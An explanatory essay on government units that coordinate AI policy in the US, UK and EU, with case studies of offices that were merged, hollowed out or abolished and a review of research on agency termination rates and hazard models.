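# Why government AI coordination offices persist or disappear, and whether they matter

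## What a coordinating office is and which ones governments have created for AI

A coordinating office is a government unit that gets other parts of government to act together and runs few or no programmes itself. Governments have created such units for illegal drugs, homeland security, climate change and their own computer systems, and, since about 2018, for artificial intelligence. Some consist of a single official near the head of government, whom journalists often call a "czar". Others are small offices, councils of officials from many agencies, or posts that every agency has to fill. A few have lasted for decades, while others disappeared soon after the leader who wanted them left office. Scholars of public administration, most of them writing about the United States, have tried to explain why some units last longer than others and to find out whether they achieve much while they exist.

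### Why governments create them

Governments divide their work among departments. Laws set out what each department may do, the legislature approves its budget for stated purposes, and a minister or secretary answers for its work and little else. This suits a matter that falls inside one department. When a matter touches all of them, each department handles the part its own laws cover, and nobody has the duty or the money to deal with the gaps.

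AI involves many government departments, and no single one is responsible for all of it. If a model can find weaknesses in software, a defence ministry may want to use it, the officials who protect power grids will fear it, a trade ministry has to decide whether companies may export it, and prosecutors will handle cases against people who misuse it. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump wrote that advanced AI raises security considerations that need "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies".

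Governments also buy AI for their own use. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, found that 17 US federal agencies held AI contracts in 2022 and 28 in 2026, while the number of contracts rose from 472 to 1,743. The Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of the contracts' potential value and the National Archives for $110,000. Without some way to agree, each agency decides alone what to test before it buys and what to tell the public.

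The two problems call for different units, because an official who oversees the agriculture department's use of chatbots has no say over what an AI company releases, and a laboratory that tests the company's newest model does not run the department's software.

A government can assign responsibility for an issue that crosses departments in a few ways. It can name one department as the lead, which then has to persuade departments of equal rank. It can create a new department, but this usually takes legislation and years of work, and the issue would still involve other departments. Or it can create a coordinating unit, which is quick and cheap and often needs only a leader's signature, though a later leader can usually undo it just as quickly.

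### Five kinds of unit

Coordinating units differ most in what they can do to the rest of government.

"Czar" is a nickname and carries no legal powers. A czar has access to the leader, a small staff, and influence that depends on the leader's support. He or she can call meetings, draft policy and bring disputes to the leader, but normally cannot spend another department's money or sign its rules. David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI and crypto czar, was formally the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. In a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump directed the special advisor and two other officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days, in coordination with the budget director and others. Such plans are mostly carried out by departments that do not answer to a czar.

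A cross-cutting office at the centre of government has a standing remit and its own staff, so its work can continue when its head leaves. It gathers information from departments, prepares decisions and services committees. The US National AI Initiative Office, within the White House's science policy office, has this form. The UK's Office for AI was similar, but it sat between two ministries rather than beside the prime minister. What such an office can achieve depends heavily on whether it has a lever, meaning a specific power over others such as spending approval, sign-off or compulsory reporting. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has strong levers because it reviews every agency's budget request and issues the memoranda that bind agencies on AI.

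The members of an interagency council have full-time jobs elsewhere. The *About CAIOC* page on the Chief AI Officers Council's site lists the Federal Chief Information Officer as chair and the agencies' chief AI officers as members, along with representatives of the White House science office and the intelligence director's office. The council says it coordinates how agencies develop and use AI, including by helping them comply with OMB's memoranda, and promotes shared templates and technical resources. Councils of this type "do not directly implement policy", as Denford and colleagues put it, but they influence how agencies coordinate and which issues they take up. A council can record an agreement among its members but has little means of overruling one who refuses.

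Chief officers work inside the agencies. OMB or the legislature requires every agency to name one person for a given function, such as a chief information officer (CIO), a chief data officer or, now, a chief AI officer (CAIO). According to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, OMB's guidance makes chief AI officers responsible for coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. The officer answers to the head of the agency, not the centre, and so has about as much influence as that head allows.

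Technical bodies run tests and write standards. The US example is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, though "CAISI" remains the more familiar name. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised in September 2026, describes the agency's work in the field as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines, standards and best practices. A technical body can learn things about a model that nobody else in government knows, but it usually cannot stop a company from releasing the model or a department from using it. It fits the definition of a coordinating office only loosely, since testing is a programme in its own right. It belongs in the group because its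 results are useful mainly to other officials, who have to decide whether to act on them.

All five differ from a line department, such as defence or agriculture, which has the legal authority, money and staff to do a job itself. They also differ from a regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has the legal power to investigate people outside government and seek penalties against them. A coordinating unit mostly gets results through what other officials do, so if a department changes course after six months of meetings, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the meetings contributed.

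Real units combine these types. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, coordinates with national authorities and builds technical expertise, but it also works on enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which makes it partly a regulator.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, combines a czar with a council. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. The vice president, two cabinet secretaries and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump did not specify the group's powers at the launch (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a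 charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and according to the White House it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The Force's leaders have nonetheless warned AI companies that they will not tolerate late reporting of incidents, and Michael is to build a system for such reports. Nothing public shows that the Force can investigate a company. Legal authority for the warning and the reporting system would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the posts that members already hold, such as Ferguson's at the commission, which can investigate companies.

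### The AI units so far

The table lists the main American, British and European units. "Legal basis" means the instrument that created the unit or now keeps it in existence.

| Unit | Kind | Since | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Office | Central office | 2021 | Statute | Still in the US Code |
| US chief AI officers | Chief officer | 2023 | Executive order, then OMB memoranda | Post still required; several vacant or unclear |
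| US Chief AI Officers Council | Council | 2024 | Executive order, then OMB memorandum | Continues, with a five-year limit |
| US AI czar | Czar | 2025 | President's appointment | Sacks left March 2026; press now calls Clayton the czar |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Czar and council | 2026 | President's announcement and a charter | At work; report due February 2027 |
| US CAISI | Technical body | 2023 | Commerce secretary's decision | Continues under its third name |
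| UK Office for AI | Cross-cutting office | 2018 | Ministers' decision | Absorbed by the science department, 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical body | 2023 | Ministers' decision | Continues; AI Safety Institute until February 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Technical body and regulator | 2024 | Commission decision; AI Act adds tasks | Continues inside the Commission |

Only one of the nine began with a statute. Congress provided for the National AI Initiative Office in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The legal database CounselStack lists the act in Title 15 of the US Code, which shows that the law behind the office has not been repealed, but not that the office has a director or a budget.

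The czar's row is awkward because there was never a post to fill. Sacks could serve only 130 days, part time. GovCIO Media treats Clayton as his replacement, and *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also uses the old nickname for Clayton. But Clayton's formal position is chair of a task force, which he holds while running the intelligence community, and Sacks is a member of the same task force. It would be equally fair to say that the czar's role ended in March and something different began in October.

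The best public record of the chief AI officers is the list that GovCIO Media updated on 19 October 2026, which covers 25 agencies. It gives the officer as "Unknown" at six of them, including the Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and shows an acting officer at seven more. The list is based largely on LinkedIn profiles and agency web pages, so "Unknown" may mean that the officer has not been announced rather than that the post is vacant. At Homeland Security, the previous officer, who was also chief information officer, left in August. An acting chief information officer replaced him in that role, but it is unclear whether he also took over the AI role.

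Names also cause confusion. In an executive order on 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in everything except statutes, but left the legal definition of AI unchanged (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose changes to the statutes (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

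A State Department cable extended the new wording to job titles in October (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The same post is now called chief SI officer at the Treasury and still called chief AI officer at the Commerce Department. The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from Clayton's group despite their nearly identical names. The task force has issued guidance on corporate compliance, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) credits that guidance to Clayton's group. Trump's order does not apply to Congress or the states, and Governor Gavin Newsom has told California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

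### Two separate questions

Whether a coordinating office lasts and whether it changes anything are separate questions, though people who argue about czars and councils tend to treat survival as a sign of success. The Chief AI Officers Council outlived a change of president and kept its form, but Denford and colleagues argue that its purpose moved from safeguards and inventories towards faster adoption. Part of their evidence, the careers of council members, is thin. They found nine names for the Trump-era council, and one of the nine, Jonathan Mayer, had left his post as the Justice Department's AI officer by early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. The orders and memoranda they compare are better evidence, and they also support the argument that the council's purpose changed.

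Sacks left after little more than a year, but the action plan he helped write remained the administration's policy.

The evidence for the two questions also differs. Researchers can record when offices were founded and closed, collect hundreds of cases, and calculate the odds of survival. To judge an office's effect, they need to know what departments would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. A long life might mean that an office is useful, or that no one objects to it enough to close it.

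The distinction matters most for safety oversight, in which someone other than an AI system's builder or user checks whether the system is acceptably safe and has some way to get the findings acted on. A testing body that survives every election while officials ignore its findings does not provide that oversight, and neither does a powerful task force that dissolves after 120 days.

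## What counts as the end of an office

Measuring how long coordinating offices last requires deciding when each one ended. This is easy when a president abolishes an office and dismisses its staff. More often, officials merge the office into a larger one, let its mandate expire, give it a new name and purpose, or leave it legally in place with no staff. Journalists and politicians use words like "dissolved" and "dismantled" for all of these.

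Suppose two offices each coordinate a government's response to floods. The president abolishes Office A, but on the next working day its twenty staff do the same job, under the same head, inside the interior department. Office B keeps its name, its web page and its section of the law, but its staff leave and nobody else takes over their duties. A researcher who works from a list of names will record that A ended and B survived, while someone who lives on a flood plain would say the opposite, because only A's work continues.

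### Five outcomes and a test

| Outcome | What happens to the legal basis | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Someone withdraws it | Stops |
| Merger | It ends, or passes to another unit | Moves to another unit |
| Lapse of a mandate | It runs out on a date or when a task is done | Stops unless someone renews the mandate |
| Renaming with a changed mission | It continues, often with amendments | Becomes different work |
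| Hollowing-out | It continues | Shrinks or stops |

Abolition, merger and lapse are all forms of termination, the formal end of an office. A renamed or hollowed-out office still exists in law. Lapse, unlike abolition, requires no decision at the time. A task force that delivers its report and stops meeting has done what its founders asked, so its end is little evidence of whether a later government disliked it.

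Five questions help to tell the outcomes apart:

- **Leader.** Does a named person hold the post, and is it that person's main job?
- **Staff.** How many people work there, compared with a year or two ago?
- **Money.** Can the office pay its people and its costs next year? Small units inside a larger office often publish no budget, so outsiders may have no answer.
- **Access.** Do its people attend the meetings where others make decisions, early enough to affect them?
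- **Output.** Has it issued a report, run a test, settled a dispute or convened other departments in the past year?

These questions are best asked at two dates, before and after the change. If the office has closed, the same questions apply to whichever unit inherited its duties. The office was merged if that unit is working, and abolished if no unit took over. If the law is intact but the staff and output have gone, the office is hollow. Staff and output deserve the most weight, because many offices run for months under an acting head, but an office without staff or output is not doing its job.

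Office A is harder to classify because its head has lost direct access to the president and now reports to the interior secretary, who has no authority over the other departments that have to act in a flood. The office kept its staff and duties, but it may find it harder to get those departments to cooperate.

### The White House pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022. Under its section of the U.S. Code, *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the director advises the president, coordinates the departments' preparations and leads a working group that must meet regularly. The section also gives the director a seat on both the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council, and requires the director to report to two congressional committees every two years. It has no expiry date.

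The office opened in 2023 and took over the duties of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*, so it began as a merger. Counts of its staff at full strength vary. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives 15 at the peak in 2024, Time gave 18 in January 2025, and a former leader of the office, writing for Think Global Health, gives more than 20. The law lets the director borrow staff from departments, and some counts may include them.

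The decline is clearer. More than half the staff were due to leave by the day Trump took office, he inherited six, and all six had gone by the end of June 2025. Sources disagree about whether the office had a leader in those months. NOTUS reports that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, was appointed to run it. The former leader says that news outlets got this wrong and that Parker joined the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) as its senior director for biosecurity. The former leader wanted to show how much damage the administration had done, but is better placed than most to know who held the job. Either way, Parker resigned that summer.

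In response to the charge of hollowing-out, a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. If so, the case looks more like a merger, with the office Congress created remaining as a shell. One piece of evidence for this is that the office's playbook for responding to outbreaks went to the NSC when the office closed down. But a successor has to pass the test too, and the most likely successor, Parker's own unit, was left empty when he resigned. Former officials could not tell NOTUS whether anyone was following the playbook.

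Output is harder to judge. Under the statute, the office's second report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, when nobody worked there. The White House science office also missed deadlines for new rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. One former official blamed turnover among staff working on these issues, though well-staffed offices miss deadlines too.

In early July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, in charge of the pandemic office, on loan from the health department. She was its only staff member. The statute caps the staff at 25 but sets no minimum, so an office of one does not break that clause. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reported that Brenner became acting head of the FDA on 30 November. It is unclear whether she still runs the pandemic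 office, and if she does, that work is now secondary to one of the largest jobs in health regulation.

A list of office names would show one office existing continuously since 2023, but not the year it was empty or its partial return. An appointment can refill a hollowed-out office, and because the law was still in force, the president could make one without asking Congress to create the office again.

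### The 2018 merger at the National Security Council

An earlier pandemic unit ended differently, and people still argue about it. The NSC's staff work in groups of specialists called directorates, one of which covered global health security. In May 2018 John Bolton, then the new national security adviser, reorganised the staff. Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, the directorate's senior director, left and the directorate ceased to exist. When COVID-19 reached the United States, former Obama officials said that Trump had dissolved his pandemic office. Tim Morrison, who had led the directorate that Bolton formed by combining three others, disputed this in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020).

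Other records provide a check on both accounts. The Press Herald reported that two members of Ziemer's team joined the unit for weapons of mass destruction and that a third official's position went to the unit for international organisations. Eight months later, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* (2019) still listed NSC directors for biodefense preparedness, biological threats and global health. Morrison credits his staff with drafting the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and coordinating the US response to Ebola in Congo. A 2018 White House memorandum gave the national security adviser the lead on biodefense policy and set up a steering committee under the health secretary.

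The staff and the output survived, so the change was a merger. But it left no senior director working only on global health, because Morrison, who held the same rank as Ziemer, was also responsible for arms control and terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledged that Ziemer's team was still in the building but argued that nobody senior was clearly in charge of outbreaks. The commentary appeared within weeks of the change, before the memorandum. The later documents answer part of its complaint, but not the point about a dedicated senior official.

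The merger also shows how much a count can depend on small choices. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* classifies the case as a dissolution, though it notes that the staff moved to other units. It dates the directorate to 2014, while CSIS dates it to the autumn of 2016, so the unit lasted either about four years or about a year and a half.

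Mergers of this kind are routine at the NSC. National Review listed several directorates that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, eliminated or merged into others from 2013 onwards. Much of their expertise moved elsewhere within the NSC, so counting each change as the end of an office would overstate how often the NSC loses expertise.

### 18F and the US Digital Service

18F was a team of government technologists founded in 2014 within the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Other agencies hired it to build or repair their software. On 1 March 2025 the agency told 18F's staff that it was eliminating the group and their jobs. No other unit took on the team or its general role as a software consultancy, so 18F is a clear case of abolition. Some services it had helped to start, such as the sign-in system Login.gov, carried on because they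 already belonged to other parts of the agency.

The US Digital Service, a White House team that recruited engineers to fix public services, continued under a new name with the same initials. In an order on his first day back in office, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk championed. The service was given an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff and far more access to departments than before. But its main work became cutting contracts and jobs and getting into agencies' data systems. In February 2025 dozens of the original staff lost their jobs, and another 21 resigned together in protest.

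The renamed service did better than before on leadership, money and access, and it was certainly producing something, but anyone who valued the old service would still say that it had ended. So the question about output has to cover the kind of output as well as the amount. Distinguishing a cosmetic renaming from a change of mission requires comparing the work before and after.

The same order also created a temporary DOGE organisation inside the service, set to lapse on 4 July 2026. But Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. A researcher could fairly choose either date for its end.

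### Weakened but still working

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, easily confused with the model-testing center CAISI) is the main US civilian agency for defending government networks and services such as power and water. It is much bigger than a coordinating office and runs its own programmes, but it also depends on getting companies and other agencies to act. It dates from 2018, and its statute is still in force.

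By late May 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Trump's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, about a quarter of those left. The agency had an acting director and no nominee for the permanent post. It did not receive early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, although other agencies did. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" when the White House discussed how to respond to such models.

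CISA still had a leader, most of its people and a budget, so it had not ended. But it had lost ground on every question, most of all on access, so it is more useful to record how far each answer has moved than to record only yes or no. The staff figures are the firmest evidence. The account of its lost influence comes largely from unnamed industry sources and from former officials, some of whom once ran the agency or its predecessor. There were also signs of recovery, as the acting director had told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people.

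An agency can also lose duties while its statute remains in force. A draft executive order from that month would have had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with help from CISA and others. Until then, CISA had played the central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning people about them. If enough duties move this way, an agency can be mostly merged into others without any announcement.

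### What happens when researchers count

Scholars who study agency survival have to settle these questions for hundreds of cases, usually from official lists. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, studied 142 independent US federal agencies that appeared in the *United States Government Manual* between 1933 and 2011. They counted an agency as terminated if the manual recorded its abolition, or if it split into new organisations, merged with another office or was absorbed by one. By that rule, 74 of the 142 had ended.

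Office A would count as ended under this rule. This has little effect on the total, because only eight of the 74 were replaced, absorbed or merged, and leaving them out would lower the share that ended from 52 percent to 46 percent. Office B is a more serious problem. The manual's entries are based on forms that agencies fill in every year, so an agency that kept sending in its form would count as surviving however few people it had left.

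Ignoring the lists and treating any large change as an ending also produces errors. Boin and colleagues tracked changes to each agency's stated mission separately from its survival, and 13 of the agencies changed theirs at least 20 times. If each change had counted as a death, those 13 alone would have had at least 260 deaths, more than three times the actual total for all 142. Counting name changes as endings causes the same problem. An office that works without a break for nine years under three names would be recorded as three offices that lasted an average of three years each. CAISI's change of name in June 2025 would count as one death and one birth.

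The study also leaves out most kinds of unit that matter for AI. Boin and colleagues excluded the component offices of agencies, because these "perish much more easily and frequently" than the agencies they belong to, and councils whose members all serve because of other posts they hold. Those two rules exclude CAISI and the Chief AI Officers Council. The NSC's health directorate would not have qualified either.

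A fairer record would list two dates for each office, when it formally ended and when its staff and output stopped, and name any unit that took over its work. The pandemic office would have no formal end date, but its record would show a stop in June 2025 and a partial restart in July 2026. Scholars studying whether presidents abolish their predecessors' offices need the formal date, while anyone asking who would coordinate the response to a new influenza strain needs the date the work stopped.

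The second date is much harder to find. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) had to file freedom-of-information requests to find out which meetings the pandemic office had convened and which plans were in use. Doing that for hundreds of offices over eighty years is impractical, so the long-run statistics mostly measure formal endings.

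## How long government agencies last and what predicts their end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that most had ended by the close of 1997. For much of the twentieth century, political scientists had assumed that government agencies hardly ever die. Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that a bureau becomes less likely to die as it ages, and Theodore Lowi made the same argument in 1979. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, seemed to confirm the assumption, finding that only about 15 percent of the US agencies existing in 1923 had ended by 1973.

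### Why one count gives 15 percent and the other 59

Lewis's abstract gives the share of agencies that ended as 62 percent, but his article counts 251 endings among 426 agencies, which is 59 percent. The 62 percent is probably the mistake, because the 251 recurs in his main statistical tables. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary for general readers, also gives 59 percent, and Lewis (2004) wrote "close to 60 per cent" in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, removed temporary agencies, two courts and a few advisory bodies from the same data and counted 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57 percent.

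Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) misquoted Lewis's result in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, writing that fewer than 40 percent of 426 organisations existing in 1946 were left in 1997. Lewis studied 426 agencies created from 1946 on, and 41 percent of them were left in 1997. An agency founded in 1990 had only seven years in which to end, so the share that ended would have been higher than 59 percent if Lewis had been able to follow every agency for fifty years.

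Kaufman worked from two snapshots, one of 1923 and one of 1973. Together they contained 421 agencies, of which 27 had ended, all from the 1923 group of roughly 180. His method missed every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, because those agencies appear in neither snapshot. Boin and colleagues list 63 federal bodies founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936, and 43 of them had closed by 1973.

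Kaufman's 1923 agencies were also unusual. Many did work that any state has to do, and they had already survived their early years. Lewis suspected another bias because Kaufman included only agencies inside the executive departments, which might be safer than independent ones. Lewis's own data suggest the opposite. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues counted the agencies in his data again and found that 185 of 291 non-independent agencies had ended, compared with 53 of 148 independent ones.

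Kaufman and Lewis also counted agency deaths differently. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared. Lewis also did so when an agency changed its name, location and functions together, even if its staff carried on. In 1949 the National Archives moved into the General Services Administration, took a slightly different name and gained new duties over federal records. Lewis treated the result as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues did not, because it had the same leader, staff and building.

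Lewis's count is the better guide for someone setting up an office today, because Kaufman's covers agencies that had already survived their early years.

### The hazard rate

The share of agencies that ended depends on how long a researcher tracked them. The hazard rate avoids this problem. It is the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year ends during that year, and a researcher can estimate it by dividing the number of endings by the total number of years the agencies existed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 to 1995, adds 23 years and one ending to Lewis's data. An agency that still existed in 1997 adds its years but no ending.

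If the hazard rate stays at *h* every year, the share of offices left after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At a rate of 3 percent, 100 offices fall to 97 after one year and about 94 after two. Fewer close each year because fewer remain, and half are gone after about 23 years. At 5 percent, half are gone after about 13.5 years.

| Hazard rate per year | Left of 100 after 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Half gone after |
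|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99 | 97 | 94 | About 230 years |
| 3% | 89 | 74 | 54 | About 23 years |
| 5% | 81 | 60 | 36 | About 13.5 years |
| 10% | 66 | 35 | 12 | About 6.6 years |

Kaufman found that 15 percent of agencies ended over fifty years, or about 0.3 percent a year. Lewis recorded 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, or 3.8 percent a year. At that rate, half of a group of agencies would end in about 18 years. The New Deal bodies had 47 endings in 1,854 agency-years, or 2.5 percent a year. These rates are averages over agencies of all ages and political circumstances, and most research has examined what raises or lowers them.

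Lewis used a Cox model, a standard method for comparing patients' survival in medical research. It treats each agency's hazard as a baseline, which can vary with age, multiplied by a factor for each of the agency's circumstances. A factor of 2 doubles the hazard and a factor of 0.5 halves it. Lewis could estimate the factors without specifying how the baseline changes with age.

### Changes of party and of president

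Lewis argued that people who oppose an agency's creation keep opposing it after they lose, and close it if they get the chance. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and angered Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. Carpenter and Lewis wrote that many Republicans resented the Office of Technology Assessment's move into subjects such as health care, an expansion that Democratic majorities had overlooked. Republicans won Congress in 1994 and closed the office the next year.

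Statistically, a president from the party opposed to the founding president raises an agency's risk of ending in a given year by about 67 percent, for example from 3 percent to 5 percent. At those rates, 81 of 100 agencies would survive a four-year term under such a president, compared with 89 otherwise.

The hazard is also about twice as high when one party controls both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then have no branch from which to protect it. A change of majority in the House of Representatives had no reliable effect alone. The hazard is highest for an agency founded when one party controlled everything and now facing a government wholly controlled by the other. Lewis put the combined increase at 236 percent by adding the separate effects. Effects multiply in a Cox model, however, and his published coefficients then give a hazard nearly five times as high as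 that of an agency with a friendly president and House under divided government. The hazard was also about 2.6 times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government to fight.

Two other datasets do not fit this pattern neatly. Kuipers and colleagues studied 142 independent agencies, the same ones used in the 2016 study of agency missions described earlier, and found that 44 of the 74 that ended did so under a president of the same party as their founder. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and Congress.

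Much of the conflict arises because Democrats held the White House without a break from 1933 to 1953, so an agency founded in 1934 could not come under a Republican president until it was nearly twenty years old. Between them, Roosevelt and Harry Truman created and also closed almost half of the agencies that ended in the 142-agency study. A count of closures by party is of little use unless it accounts for how long the agencies spent under each party, as Lewis's method does.

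Boin and colleagues allowed for it and still found no significant effect of a Republican president on the New Deal bodies. A Republican House seemed to raise the risk of an agency ending, the reverse of Lewis's pattern. But Republican presidents and majorities account for only about seven of the 47 endings, too few to settle the question. Lewis's sample is larger, and nearly half of its agency-years were under a president of the other party, so it deserves more weight here.

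Kuipers and colleagues' study of 142 agencies found that young agencies were especially vulnerable once the president who created them had left office, whatever the successor's party. A new president may not oppose an inherited office but may simply have no use for it. The AI units that President Biden's administration created in 2023 can't be used to separate the effect of the founder's departure from that of a change of party, because both happened on the same day in January 2025.

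### Age

Downs and Lowi thought that an agency's risk of termination is highest at birth and falls steadily as it gains clients and allies who will defend it. Scholars who study how politicians design agencies implied that the risk starts low, because the founding coalition protects a new agency, and rises as that coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third account, based on how politicians learn. In their model, a politician cannot see directly whether an agency is competent or loyal. She learns only from occasional bad news, such as a scandal or a visible failure, which arrives at random moments. She tracks *S(t)*, the total damage the agency has caused minus what an average agency would have caused by the same age. Because closing the agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, she waits until *S(t)* passes a higher threshold than the one at which closure first looks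 worthwhile. A little more time might show that the agency was merely unlucky.

In this model, the hazard of termination starts at zero, when there is no news to judge an agency by. It rises as bad agencies accumulate failures, then falls once the worst have been terminated and the survivors have reassuring records. A good agency may never reach the threshold for termination.

Among 398 agencies, the hazard of termination in the fifth year was about double that in the first, and it was clearly lower in several of the years from the ninth to the sixteenth. The later fall is better established than the early rise, since the difference between the first and fifth years is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at five years in their abstract and at twelve in their conclusion, and their year-by-year estimates cannot distinguish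 year two from year five.

Kuipers and colleagues used different methods and also found that the risk of termination rises and then falls with age. Agencies aged three to eight years had more than three times the hazard of younger ones and about four times that of older ones. The two studies share some agencies and rely on the same government manual, so they are not fully independent. Still, nobody found evidence that the risk keeps climbing with age, and the first year does not appear to be the most dangerous.

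The cause of the hump is less certain. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that the same curve would appear if an agency's founding coalition faded while new allies slowly gathered. No one has directly tested whether closures follow scandals and failures, as the learning model requires.

### Deficits and the cost of closing

Carpenter and Lewis predicted that governments would close fewer agencies when budgets are tight, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, relocation and deals to win over its supporters, and the government normally hands the agency's duties to another body that needs funding. When Republicans tried to abolish the Energy Department in the mid-1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would have to continue anyway. She cited a congressional estimate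 that an earlier plan to abolish the department would have saved $3.5 million, the cost of her office and staff.

The results give some support to Carpenter and Lewis's prediction. A deficit $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a hazard of termination about a third lower. But governments with spare money also create large new agencies that absorb smaller ones, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four earlier bodies, and this could explain part of the association. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of agencies created each year, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant in the Cox model. It was close to significant in their other two models.

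The argument also depends on closure being expensive, as it is for a department with thousands of staff. A White House office of six people, most of them on loan from elsewhere, costs almost nothing to close, so there is little reason to expect a deficit to make its closure less likely.

### Design and adaptation

Founders who expect to lose power can try to protect an agency by insulating it, for example with fixed terms for its leaders, a board with members from both parties, or a place outside the cabinet departments. A later Congress can repeal any of these protections. Lewis argued in 2004 that insulation still helps because it limits presidents' influence over the agency, so its decisions stay close to what the typical member of Congress wants and Congress has less reason to close it. In his data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997, insulated agencies lasted longer.

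Boin and colleagues tested the same features on the New Deal bodies. This comparison is cleaner because all 63 began under one president during one economic crisis. Thirty percent lasted five years or less, while 32 percent lasted at least fifty. Sixteen, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Tennessee Valley Authority, still existed in 2007.

Insulation helped these bodies only after several years. A board or commission at the top raised the risk of termination for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Independence from existing departments did the same, with the change at about five and a half years. A likely reason, which the study did not test, is that an independent board has no powerful minister to defend it while it is new or to interfere with it later. The results on distance from the president are too unstable to use, because one measure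 showed that closeness helped at first and harmed later, and another showed nearly the reverse.

Expiry dates had no significant effect on how long the New Deal bodies lasted, and several bodies outlived theirs. Among the 142 independent agencies, however, a built-in expiry date raised the hazard of termination to about 2.6 times the normal level.

Boin and colleagues concluded that founders should give an agency room to adapt, because no design protects it at every age. Kuipers and colleagues tested whether adaptation helps by counting the purposes each agency added to or dropped from its mission in the government manual, and found no significant effect on survival. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, because the estimate for added purposes is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a cut of more than 90 percent in the risk of termination to a rise of more than half. Agencies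 can also adapt without changing their mission statements, such as by hiring different people.

Size had a much clearer effect in that study. Agencies in the bottom quarter by budget had nearly four times the hazard of the rest. Kuipers and colleagues also found that agencies became more vulnerable once there were more than 64 of them, which they attributed to competition for money and political support. But the number of agencies changes slowly, so this finding may reflect other differences between decades.

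### Coordinating offices in the samples

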